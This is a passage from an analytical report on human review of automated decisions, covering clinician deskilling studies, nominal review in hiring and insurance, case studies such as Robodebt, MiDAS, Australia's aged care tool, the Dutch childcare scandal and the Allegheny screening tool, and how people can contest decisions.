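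Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the newer analysis, or about 9 per cent, tested the AI by itself. Buyers can expect the same gap in a vendor's evidence. A trial can show that staff do better with a tool than without it, but the tool must also be tested alone to show whether staff improve on its results, which is the purpose of having a reviewer.

### Do doctors lose skill after using AI?

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for loss of skill among endoscopists in routine practice. Four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspected polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy, and from then on it was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without AI in the three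 months after.

The 19 doctors were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795). After it arrived, they found one in 22.4 per cent of patients (145 of 648) when working without it. The fall of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) persisted after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

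Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. But at the same time, in January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors may have been more rushed, but the researchers had no data on how long each examination took. The patients from the waiting lists may also have differed in ways the adjustment did not account for.

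The results with AI make it harder to dismiss explanations other than lost skill. In the same three months, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which is also below the original 28.4 per cent, although that difference could be due to chance. If lost skill were the whole explanation, the loss would have to be large enough to cancel out everything the software added. A busier clinic or a different mix of patients would lower detection rates both with and without AI, even if doctors had lost no skill.

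A newer trial in Norway found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of patients in whom the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

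| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with the software. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well after using the software as before, so they apparently neither learned from it nor lost skill.

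The two studies don't quite contradict each other. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once doctors stop using the software. Another possibility is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on the software, and so didn't lose much by using it. It didn't improve their results, and some doctors found its alerts disturbing.

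*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence on lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, and treats that result as an early signal. That seems right. A hospital has good reason to track how its doctors perform without AI, but it can't yet assume that they will get worse.

### Review in name only

Some reviewers don't look at the case at all, which is a different problem from automation bias. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, found signs of this when it spoke to more than 30 employers about automated recruitment. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, most thought their software only supported decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and picked the candidates for the next round. But managers often seemed unlikely to look at candidates with low scores.

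The regulator gives the example of a tool that rates each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review every score. In practice she studies the green candidates, reads some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. Successful candidates therefore get a human decision and rejected candidates get an automated one, although the same manager handled both. The benefit office's rule, under which software may award but only an officer may refuse, directs human attention to refusals instead.

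The volume of applications explains much of this. The ICO's *Key findings* describes a company with about 10,000 applications for 100 jobs. Spending five minutes on each would take a manager 833 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. The regulator found that employers use automated tools for jobs with many applicants to work more efficiently and hire faster. Reviewing every application properly would cancel much of that gain.

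The evidence in the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* is limited. The report describes the exercise as voluntary engagement, "not an audit or investigation", and says only that many employers are "likely" to be relying on solely automated decisions. The ICO didn't examine outcomes, so nobody knows how many good candidates were rated red.

Surveys give a more reassuring picture. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites government research in which 84 per cent of organisations that use AI said they check its output, and only 2 per cent reported no oversight. Those figures cover all kinds of AI, not just recruitment tools. They also depend on what each organisation counts as checking, so the manager who glances at the red candidates could truthfully answer yes.

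In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported from internal records that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. By their account, a system called PxDx checked whether the diagnosis on each claim was one for which Cigna would pay for the treatment, and doctors refused the mismatched claims in batches without opening the patients' files.

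Cigna disputed the report. It described PxDx as a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI, and said that the check came after treatment, so nobody was denied care. But patients can still be left with the bill, and a fixed list can replace a doctor's judgement as completely as a machine-learning model can.

Patients sued in California in July 2023, alleging that Cigna had denied them the individual medical review they were entitled to. In 2025 a federal judge allowed part of the case to proceed, finding those claims plausible enough to continue. The ruling didn't establish how the doctors had worked, and the figure of 1.2 seconds comes from the journalists.

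### Does a required reviewer legitimise a bad system?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that requiring a reviewer can do harm. He draws on research suggesting that people can't reliably do what the policies require, such as noticing when an algorithm is wrong. But the requirement reassures legislators and the public, so an agency can adopt a system that would have been unacceptable without a reviewer. When the system fails, the officer who approved its output gets the blame.

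Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm suits the decision at all and that evidence supports the planned form of oversight, and would give the public a chance to examine both claims.

His premise about people is too general. The participants who identified birds corrected most of the AI's mistakes, and the Swedish radiologists who read mammograms with AI support found more cancers than those without it. How well reviewers catch mistakes depends on the task. But this variation strengthens the case for his remedy, because it means an agency should not assume that its own reviewers have a good catch rate.

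The claim about legitimacy depends on what the agency would do without the requirement for human review. If it would drop the system, the reviewer has helped bring a bad system into use. If it would run the system anyway, even a poor reviewer is better than none on the riskiest cases. In the example with 10,000 cases, reviewers who caught only 20 per cent of mistakes saved €43,000 when they reviewed the riskiest 500.

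Mitchell and colleagues want to keep the reviewer and redesign the work around her. They argue that developers and employers should design for her attention as they do for the software's performance. Vaccaro and colleagues favour dividing the task so that software does only the parts it is clearly better at. Only three of their 106 experiments used a fixed division of this kind, and the average gain (0.22) could easily be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, studies that divided the work had better results, but they may also have differed from the others in other ways.

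The opposite approach is to remove the reviewer. Where software does better alone and staff mostly change correct answers to wrong ones, review costs money and adds mistakes. Staff could test the software and hear appeals instead. Removing the reviewer can even give the people served more control. Many of the employers in the recruitment study believed that a person was deciding, so they hadn't set up the safeguards that UK law requires for automated decisions. Rejected candidates got neither a proper review nor the information they needed to request one. An employer that acknowledged its rejections were automated would have to give candidates an explanation and someone to complain to.

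Removing the reviewer makes sense only if the law allows it and the provider has measured how well both the software and the staff handle the cases in question, including those involving groups that the software may treat badly. The provider also needs another way to find mistakes. Few providers meet these conditions, because few have measured what their reviewers do. For most, the sensible first step is to improve the review and check whether it works.

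### A review procedure for the benefit office

The invented office could organise its review of refusals as follows. Most of these measures appear in Mitchell and colleagues' list of ways to support reviewers, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Measure | What the office does | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement first | The officer records "pay" or "refuse" before she sees the recommendation | Yes, in laboratory experiments |
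| Reasons and evidence on screen | The payslip and wage record appear beside the income figure | Often for explanations, with mixed results; rarely for source documents |
| Time per case | Each claim gets 40 minutes, and officers have no target for claims closed | Little direct evidence |
| Override without penalty | An override takes one click and a short reason, with no supervisor's signature | Partly: child-welfare staff who could override a risk score did so more often when it was wrong |
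| Planted errors | Each officer gets two fictional claims a week with a wrong recommendation | As a measurement, yes; as a cure for fading vigilance, hardly |
| Practice without the system | Officers decide some claims with the software switched off | Only indirectly |

Recording a judgement first adds little work here, because the officers read the whole file anyway. In an office that uses recommendations to save reading time, it would remove most of the saving. Officers may also dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that let them rely too much on the output, so a staff satisfaction survey is a poor way to judge this measure.

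It also gives the office a record of the officer's own answer, the software's answer and the final decision for every claim. If a panel of senior officers then determines the right answer for a random sample of claims, the office can make the same comparison as the meta-analysis, using its own staff and claims.

Explanations are the measure researchers have studied most, but they help less than one might expect. In the 2024 analysis, they did not significantly change how well people and AI performed together. In Vaccaro and colleagues' newer analysis, people gained more from AI when it provided explanations, but that result is exploratory and compares people using AI only with people working alone. An explanation can also be wrong, or bias the reviewer towards the AI's decision. Even an accurate explanation can hide an error in the data. "Refused because income exceeds the limit" may correctly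 state why a claim was refused, even if the recorded income includes a stranger's wages. The payslip is more useful because the officer can check the income figure against it.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure the catch rate, because the office already knows the right answers. Two a week for each of four officers comes to 96 in twelve weeks. If the officers catch 60 per cent of them, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 20. For a single officer, with 24 planted errors, the margin is about 20 points. Three months of results are therefore enough to judge the office's procedure, but too few to rank its officers.

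The planted claims take five hours and twenty minutes a week, more than half of the ten hours the office had left for mismatched records and phone calls. They have to be fictional, so that nobody loses their rent money if an officer misses one, and they have to resemble real mistakes, or officers will learn to recognise them. An officer who overrode every refusal would catch every planted error, so the office also has to check for wrongly overridden refusals. A colleague should decide a sample of the overridden claims again without knowing the outcome.

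The office's ordinary records provide signals that are easier to collect. If officers approve claims faster and faster while their approval rate stays the same, they may have stopped reading them. A falling override rate is harder to interpret, because the software may have improved. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure tends to stop working once it becomes a target. If managers reward overrides, officers will override the software even when it is right.

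Regular practice without the system may not be enough to prevent lost skill. In the Polish study, doctors still did 47 per cent of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, far more practice than most offices could offer, yet their unaided results got worse. Either the decline had another cause or practice alone doesn't prevent it. Having officers decide some claims without the system is still worthwhile, because it shows how well they decide by themselves.

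If the catch rate is still 20 per cent after these changes, the office should stop counting the review as a safeguard. For irregular incomes, where officers are probably better than the software, it could withhold the software's recommendation and let officers decide. For steady wages, it could send each proposed refusal to the claimant before making it final, attach the wage record, and ask whether she has ever worked for the employer listed.

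## Public benefits and care: where staff lost or kept the power to override

In the invented benefit office, an officer who disagrees with the software can read the file and change the outcome. Many real agencies work differently. In one Australian and one Michigan scheme, agencies used software to accuse people of owing money before any officer had looked at their records. Australia's aged care assessors now interview each applicant but can't change the software's result. Dutch officials could clear a family that software had flagged, but didn't know the reason for the flag. Child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania could look up a family's history and overrule the software's risk score.

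The Dutch and Pennsylvanian systems learned from past cases. The other three applied fixed rules.

### Robodebt: a year's income divided by 26

Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that the Australian government ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019 to recover welfare overpayments. Software took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with the income she had reported each fortnight while on benefits. If the average was higher, she had to explain the difference. If she didn't reply, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the department calculated a debt from the average.

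Suppose a claimant earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no income. The software would spread her earnings evenly over all 26 fortnights and count A$1,000 of undeclared income in each fortnight on benefits. She would have to repay much of what she had received. Averaging works for people with steady earnings, which people who need benefits for part of a year rarely have.

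Officers had sometimes used averages before the software was introduced, but they had typically looked at a discrepancy first and could ask the employer for payslips. The new scheme left that work to the person accused, and cases rose from roughly 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

In 2014, government lawyers advised that the law did not allow debts based on averages. In early 2017, a compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, wrote to the head of her department about the false debts. That March, a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, and it kept relying on averages alone in other cases until November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

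When the same court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of it. The royal commission that reported in 2023 heard from two mothers whose sons died by suicide after being pursued for debts. It calculated that the scheme cost the government about A$565 million more than it saved. The government cancelled or refunded the debts, paid A$112 million under the settlement, and agreed in September 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

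Being able to override the system would have helped only if officers had also been free to reject the averages. Officers told to treat an average as proof would have issued the same false debts, only more slowly. Losing the inquiry that used to come before a debt mattered more than losing the power to override.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which the state's unemployment agency launched in October 2013, went further and decided that people had committed fraud. It compared claims with employers' records and sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over the weeks, which created false discrepancies similar to Robodebt's.

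The software then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that she had stopped checking when her benefits ended. One question was whether she had deliberately given false information. If she didn't answer within ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud. The penalty was four times the alleged overpayment, so a US$1,000 discrepancy became a US$5,000 debt before interest. The agency could take the money from her wages and tax refunds.

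Fraud requires intent, which is a matter of judgement, but the rules treated a claimant's failure to answer the questionnaire as evidence of intent. An officer could have telephoned and might have learned that the claimant had never seen the questionnaire, or that the claimant's employer had made the mistake.

The agency stopped issuing fully automatic fraud findings in August 2015, after complaints and a federal lawsuit. It later reviewed 22,427 of them and found that about 93 per cent did not involve fraud. It also reviewed about 31,000 findings in which staff had played some part, and 44 per cent of those were wrong too.

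Staff involvement seems to have made a large difference, though the agency did not assign cases to staff at random and may have given them clearer ones. But staff were still wrong in 44 per cent of the cases they called fraud, which made them a very weak safeguard. The agency's standard of proof was probably as much to blame as the lack of staff review. The agency refunded about US$21 million, and in 2022 the state agreed to a further US$20 million settlement with people it had wrongly accused.

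### Australia's aged care assessors

Since 1 November 2025, software has determined how much home care the Australian government will fund for an older person. An assessor visits or calls and enters details of the person's health, mobility and circumstances into the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). One algorithm then sets the funding level, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The health department describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, not machine learning, according to The Medical Republic's *Computers still decide who gets care*.

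The official procedure in the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) includes people at every stage. A clinically trained staff member decides whether someone qualifies for an assessment. The assessor then completes the assessment tool and writes a support plan. If the assessor has no clinical training, a clinical colleague must ask the questions that need clinical judgement. A "delegate", who exercises powers on behalf of the department's head, approves the plan.

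According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), staff can shape the support plan and approve some services, but only within the limits that the software's result sets. They can't replace the result on eligibility, funding or priority, even if they consider it clinically wrong. The delegate's approval looks like level 5 on the ten-level scale, but for funding and priority it is closer to level 7, because she can't choose a different result.

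The department's early guidance promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before launch, according to Liao in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. One delegate said in an online forum that staff had learned about the override in training that May, as quoted in HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn’t replace assessors* (2026).

The same article describes an assessor who adjusted the inputs to get clients a better result. The account is anonymous and comes from a trade publication that strongly opposes the tool, so it can't show how common the practice is. But an assessor who can't change a result she thinks is wrong still controls the answers that produce it. If she exaggerates a client's difficulty with walking, the client may get the right amount of care, but the department's record will be false. An open override would keep the answers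 accurate and show where assessors disagree with the algorithm. The department could then use those disagreements to improve the algorithm.

### How often is the aged care tool wrong?

Nobody has published an error rate. Liao reports 989 requests for review since the launch, compared with 170 in the whole 2024–25 financial year under the old system. By early June 2026, the department had closed 606 of them:

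| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Original decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not explained | 65 |

The department changed 132 of the 224 decisions that it clearly affirmed or altered, or 59 per cent. Even if it affirmed all 65 unexplained decisions as well, the share would be 46 per cent. People ask for a review when they think something is wrong, so the share among everyone assessed is probably much lower. The figures also don't show whether the algorithm weighed the answers badly or the assessor ticked the wrong box.

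The low number of requests doesn't show that the tool is accurate either. A review can take up to 90 days, as HelloCare's *Government quietly tweaks aged care algorithm rules, but the fundamental problem remains* (2026) points out, and many frail people won't start one. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, says it has given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Its members earn more when clients get more funding, but they also know the clients.

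Social Mag describes a complaint about a woman with a progressive neurological disease who was told to expect a wait of ten to eleven months, despite needing a lot of help. In June 2026 the government created a separate priority route for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated how urgent their cases were. The route does not help people who are declining just as quickly from other conditions.

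More than 6,400 people died while waiting for Support at Home funding, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*. That figure is weak evidence about the algorithm, because a queue forms whenever there are fewer funded places than people who need them, and some very old people will die in any queue. A wrong priority changes who waits, since moving one person up moves somebody else down, and that person is unlikely to find out.

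### The government's defence

The government's main argument for the algorithm is that it makes decisions more consistent. Two assessors might give the same person different amounts of care, and the department says a standard method shares out limited funding more fairly. Sam Rae, the aged care minister, told Parliament in February that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input" but relies on it. The algorithm does rely on the answers assessors enter, but the dispute is about whether assessors can change the result.

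Consistency helps people, especially those who are bad at arguing their case. But assessors still decide how to describe each person, so some inconsistency remains in the inputs.

The department also defends its testing, citing 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, which it used to adjust the funding algorithm. Yet Liao reports that officials told a Senate hearing that the algorithm had never been trialled before launch. The two claims could both be true, because a department can test whether assessors understand the questions without testing what happens when the algorithm's result becomes final.

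Rae argued that giving assessors an override would cost "in the order of $6 to $11 billion" and make people wait about five months longer. Egan (2026), in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, calls these claims unsubstantiated. For comparison, HeadTopics puts the whole aged care budget at A$44 billion.

The estimate is also hard to reconcile with Rae's view that the tool fails only a "small number of people", since correcting so few cases should cost little. Overrides could cost billions only if assessors used them far more often, either because the tool gives many people too little or because assessors would be too generous. The second possibility is serious because assessors visit people who need help at home, and someone else pays for the help they approve.

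The government could use the benefit office's method to find out which explanation is right. Assessors would record their own funding level before seeing the algorithm's, and a panel of geriatricians would judge the cases where the two differ. This would also give a much better estimate of the cost.

### The Senate's bill and the escalation route

Opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to restore the override, and the Senate passed it shortly before the 2026 winter break, with only the governing Labor Party against. According to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*, it would:

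- let qualified assessors overturn a result if they believe that the tool has underestimated a person's needs or priority;
- require decision notices to be more transparent about the tool's part in the decision;
- allow a new assessment for anyone assessed since 1 November 2025.

As described there, assessors could override the algorithm to raise a result that was too low, but there is no mention of lowering one that was too high. A one-way override makes the government's worry about cost more reasonable, because even random disagreement between assessors and the algorithm would increase spending.

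The government offered two narrower changes. In June it let staff correct mistakes in a completed assessment. HelloCare reports that if the corrected answers produce a different funding level, the assessor's manager decides which of the two results is more appropriate. The manager can choose only between these two outputs of the same algorithm, and the change doesn't help when every answer is accurate but the result is still wrong.

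On the day of the Senate vote, Rae promised that a delegate would be able to escalate a case to the "System Governor", the head of the health department, who could then decide it differently. The Older Persons Advocacy Network welcomed the idea but wanted to know how people could appeal and how the escalation route would deal with changes in their health.

The bill would leave the decision with someone who has met the applicant. The escalation route would give it to a department that has to stay within its budget, and probably to an official who knows the applicant only from the file. Escalation should make decisions more consistent, but it adds another queue for people whose main complaint is often the long wait.

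A better compromise might be to let assessors raise or lower results, with a written reason, and have senior clinicians check a random sample. If one assessment organisation raised 30 per cent of results and a similar one raised 3 per cent, the department would know to investigate the difference.

In the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority, the government shut down debate on the bill. A Labor senator, Anita Green, had argued that unrestricted discretion would undermine fairness and slow access, according to Aged Care Insite's *Aged care wait times fall as human override debate intensifies* (2026). The government also pointed to shorter waits. By 30 June 2026, people with medium priority were waiting five to six months, down from eight to nine. But the government had released 83,000 additional places in the previous financial year, which would shorten the queue whether or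 not the tool ranked people correctly.

### The Ombudsman's findings

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry into the tool in April 2026 and reported on 26 October. He found that the department had administered the system unreasonably, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). He also concluded that the department had failed to follow two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission. One covered review, plain language and published rules, and the other called for a body to monitor and audit automated decisions.

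The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, wrote that the department did not understand "what legal framework it was meant to create", according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. Social Mag reports that he also criticised the department for making too little use of complaints to find faults. If 40 families complain about the same kind of result, somebody should check the rule behind it, even if each complaint gets an answer.

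His inquiry did not test whether the results were clinically correct or estimate how many people had received a wrong one. It therefore supports the case that the department built and ran the system badly, but does not show how inaccurate the algorithm is. The department published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use it to reproduce people's results.

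He recommended changing the law so that delegates could substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or not in the person's best interests. The department "noted" the recommendation, which does not commit it to act. In November a Senate committee made 19 recommendations, which also included a legal power to override.

Staff still had no such power at that point. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to start in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of the year.

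### Dutch reviewers who did not know why a file was flagged

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a risk model trained on past applications for childcare benefit to score each application. Officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores but received no information about why those scores were high, as Amnesty International describes in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality.

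An official in that position can't judge the reason for a flag and can only search the file for something wrong. Suppose 10 per cent of families, whatever their nationality, have a small defect in their paperwork, such as a missing signature. If the model flags 50 of every 1,000 Dutch families and 200 of every 1,000 others, careful officials will find 5 defects in the first group and 20 in the second. Even though the officials treat every file equally, the foreign families are penalised at four times the rate. If somebody then trains the model on those findings without allowing for who was checked, its results will appear to confirm that foreign families are riskier.

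Small defects were disastrous because of how the authority read the law. Parents who couldn't prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could have to repay a whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

The model was only one cause of the scandal. In 2014, officials themselves decided to stop payments to about 300 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency. They had the authority to decide otherwise, but the power to override does little to help families whom staff already suspect.

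Parents and their lawyers fought the decisions for years. The National Ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and journalists and members of parliament uncovered much of what else had gone wrong. The government resigned in January 2021. More than 40,000 parents have since qualified for compensation, which normally starts at €30,000. The money can't reverse all the harm, as some families had lost their homes or custody of their children.

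### The Allegheny tool: staff who could overrule the score

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a machine-learning tool called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool at its child-welfare hotline in August 2016. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect, the tool uses county records to predict how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years, shown as a score from 1 to 20. A hotline worker decides whether to send an investigator, but the highest scores trigger an investigation unless a supervisor approves an exception.

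A technical fault then miscalculated some of the tool's inputs, so for a time it displayed wrong scores, and nobody had told the staff. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores with the correct inputs and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when departing from it needed a supervisor's approval.

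This is stronger evidence than most laboratory experiments can offer, because the workers were making real decisions and didn't know that anyone would study their response to a fault. They could also check the score against the allegation, which the model doesn't use, and the family's history, which they could look up. The Dutch officials had a file too, but no way to tell what the score was supposed to mean. However, the study counts a score as wrong if it differs from the corrected score, so it doesn't show that the workers' decisions turned out better for the children.

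*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) later analysed four years of hotline decisions. If the county had followed the algorithm alone, the share of reports leading to an investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black than for white children. With workers making the decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the algorithm's weaknesses. The effect of their decisions on accuracy was less clear.

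The comparison is with an algorithm that decides everything, which the county never tried, so it doesn't show that workers would have done worse without the tool. A study by Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan compared outcomes before and after the tool arrived and found that it had narrowed racial gaps in what happened after a report. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan led the tool's development, which is a reason for some caution. But both findings can be true, because workers can correct some of the score's errors even if it also corrects some of their prejudices.

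The workers' control had limits. In another interview study from 2022, Kawakami and colleagues found that workers knew little about how the tool arrived at its scores and felt pressure from the organisation over how they used the scores. Families had almost no control. The county did not tell them their scores, so a parent could not point out that a score drew on somebody else's record. The county was still using the tool in January 2023, when the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was examining whether it discriminated against families with disabilities.

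### What five cases can prove

These five systems are a poor sample. Courts, ombudsmen and royal commissions investigate systems that have hurt people, not software that has calculated pensions correctly for 20 years. Many fully automated systems may work well, and many others may fail without anyone noticing, particularly if each person loses only a few euros. Allegheny is well documented because the county let researchers study it, and an agency willing to do that may also manage its staff better than most.

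These five cases therefore don't show that overrides prevent disasters. Staff had weak control in the four bad systems and strong control in the better one, but the systems differed in too many other ways. Robodebt relied on a calculation that the law didn't allow, and the Dutch authority demanded a year's money back over a missing receipt. An agency that treats claimants as suspects will probably both write harsh rules and give its officers little room to soften them.

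Comparisons within a single system are more informative because much else stays the same. In Michigan, findings made with some staff involvement were wrong about half as often as fully automatic ones, although the two sets of cases may have differed. In Allegheny, workers partly compensated for a fault that full automation would have passed on to families. Both cases suggest that staff can catch mistakes, but the Michigan figures also show how many they can miss when they apply a bad standard.

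Staff seem to need both the authority to change a result and information that doesn't come from the software. The Dutch officials weren't told why a case was flagged, while Australia's aged care assessors have the information but not the authority. Australia's problem looks easier to fix, since the assessors have already met the person and know what they would change.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Integrated Assessment Tool | Dutch risk model | Allegheny tool |
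|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | Fixed rules | Fixed rules | Fixed rules, according to the department | Machine learning | Machine learning |
| **What staff could do** | Little before a debt went out | Nothing in fully automatic findings | Enter and correct answers, but not replace the result | Clear or pursue a flagged family without knowing the reason for the flag | Overrule the score, with a supervisor's approval for the highest |
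| **How errors arose** | Annual income spread evenly over 26 fortnights | False discrepancies, and silence treated as fraud | Disputed; no published error rate | Nationality as a risk indicator, and harsh repayment rules | A fault in the inputs displayed wrong scores |
| **Who noticed** | Recipients, a compliance officer, a tribunal member | Claimants and their lawyers | Assessors, families, providers | Parents, lawyers, the National Ombudsman, journalists | Workers departed from wrong scores; researchers measured it |
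| **Harm** | At least A$1.76 billion claimed unlawfully from about 433,000 people | About 21,000 false findings among the automatic cases reviewed | Some people with urgent needs told to wait for months; total unknown | More than 40,000 parents eligible for compensation | No measured total; racial gap in investigations of 9 points |
| **What was reversed** | Debts cancelled or refunded, plus compensation | Refunds of about US$21 million and a US$20 million settlement | At least 132 decisions by early June 2026; no override as of November | Compensation, normally from €30,000 | Workers avoided some errors before they took effect |

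## Giving people a way to reach a person and contest a decision

Recipients, parents and their lawyers noticed many of the mistakes in Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch childcare benefit scandal before officials admitted them. They knew their own wages and families, but it took them years to get wrong decisions reversed. A provider can use that knowledge much sooner if the people it serves have a working way to contest decisions.

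### Six steps to a corrected decision

Suppose the benefit office refuses a claim because a stranger's wages are in the file. The claimant needs six things, in order.

Someone who wants to contest a decision first has to find out that the office has made it and what part software played. Michigan often sent its fraud questionnaires to online accounts that people had stopped checking. An office can detect this failure by counting the notices that nobody opens and the people who first get in touch after their payments stop.

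The reason given for a decision has to be specific enough for the person to dispute. If a refusal letter says "we counted €900 from Miller Cleaning in March", an applicant can reply that she has never worked there. She can't do that if it only says "your income exceeds the limit". The letters are too vague if callers keep asking why the office refused them, or if their appeals argue about the wrong thing.

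The claimant then needs a way to correct the record, preferably without a formal appeal. The correction fails if the office fixes only its own copy and the wage database sends the same error again the next month. Repeated reports of the same mistake from one claimant are a sign of this failure.

Some problems don't fit a correction form, so customers also need a way to reach a person. A chatbot can prevent this if it keeps offering the same help page. Companies often judge a support chatbot by the share of conversations that end without a member of staff getting involved, so a customer who gives up counts as a success. Abandoned calls and repeat contacts within a week are better signs of trouble.

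The person who reviews a contested decision must be able to decide the case afresh, with the power to consider new evidence and change the result. An officer who only checks whether the software applied its rules correctly will reject every complaint about a wrong wage record. A reversal rate near zero and rejection letters that repeat the wording of the original refusal are warning signs that reviewers aren't making fresh decisions.

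Finally, the office should protect people from harm while it reviews their cases. It can keep paying an existing claimant, but a new claimant would need a provisional payment. This step has failed if people win their appeals after losing their homes, a real danger when a review can take up to 90 days, as in Australian aged care. Protecting the person who appeals can also be wrong. A ride-hailing platform that lets a driver keep working while he contests an assault complaint puts passengers at risk. It would do better to suspend him, decide within days, and pay him for lost shifts if it clears him.

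When contesting a decision takes several steps, weaknesses at each step add up quickly. If there are six steps and each works for 80 per cent of the wrongly refused people who reach it, only 26 per cent of all those wrongly refused will complete the process.

### Do people accept software more readily if they can adjust it?

The claimant could also have some control before the decision, for instance by correcting a figure that the software proposes. The best-known evidence that a little control changes people's attitudes is in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018). In the first experiment, 288 people forecast how well school students had done in a maths test, and earned more for accurate forecasts. They could rely on their own judgement or on a statistical model, which they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average.

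When participants had to take the model's forecasts as they were, 32 per cent chose the model. When they could move each forecast by up to 10 points, 76 per cent did. A second experiment varied the size of the permitted change:

| Largest permitted change to a forecast | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| 2 points | 71% |
| 5 points | 71% |
| 10 points | 68% |

Participants seemed to want some control, but not necessarily much. Those who could adjust the forecasts did better on average because more of them used the model.

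Later studies support part of this. Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process*, again found that people used an algorithm more if they could change its output, while letting them influence its inputs helped much less. Lingwei Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion: A Comparison between Process and Outcome Control*, only partly reproduced the original effect. In their experiments, people were more willing to use a model if they could choose its type of algorithm, but not if they could choose its input factors.

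The participants in all these experiments were forecasting outcomes for other people or things, so they were more like the benefit officer than the claimant. A claimant has her own rent at stake and may care more about the result than about taking part. In the second experiment, people who could adjust the model's forecasts by only 2 points were as willing to use it as people who could adjust them by 10, although they could correct much less. A provider could therefore make people more satisfied by giving them a control that hardly changes anything, so it shouldn't judge an appeal route by how satisfied people are with it.

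### Medicare Advantage: few appeals, many reversals

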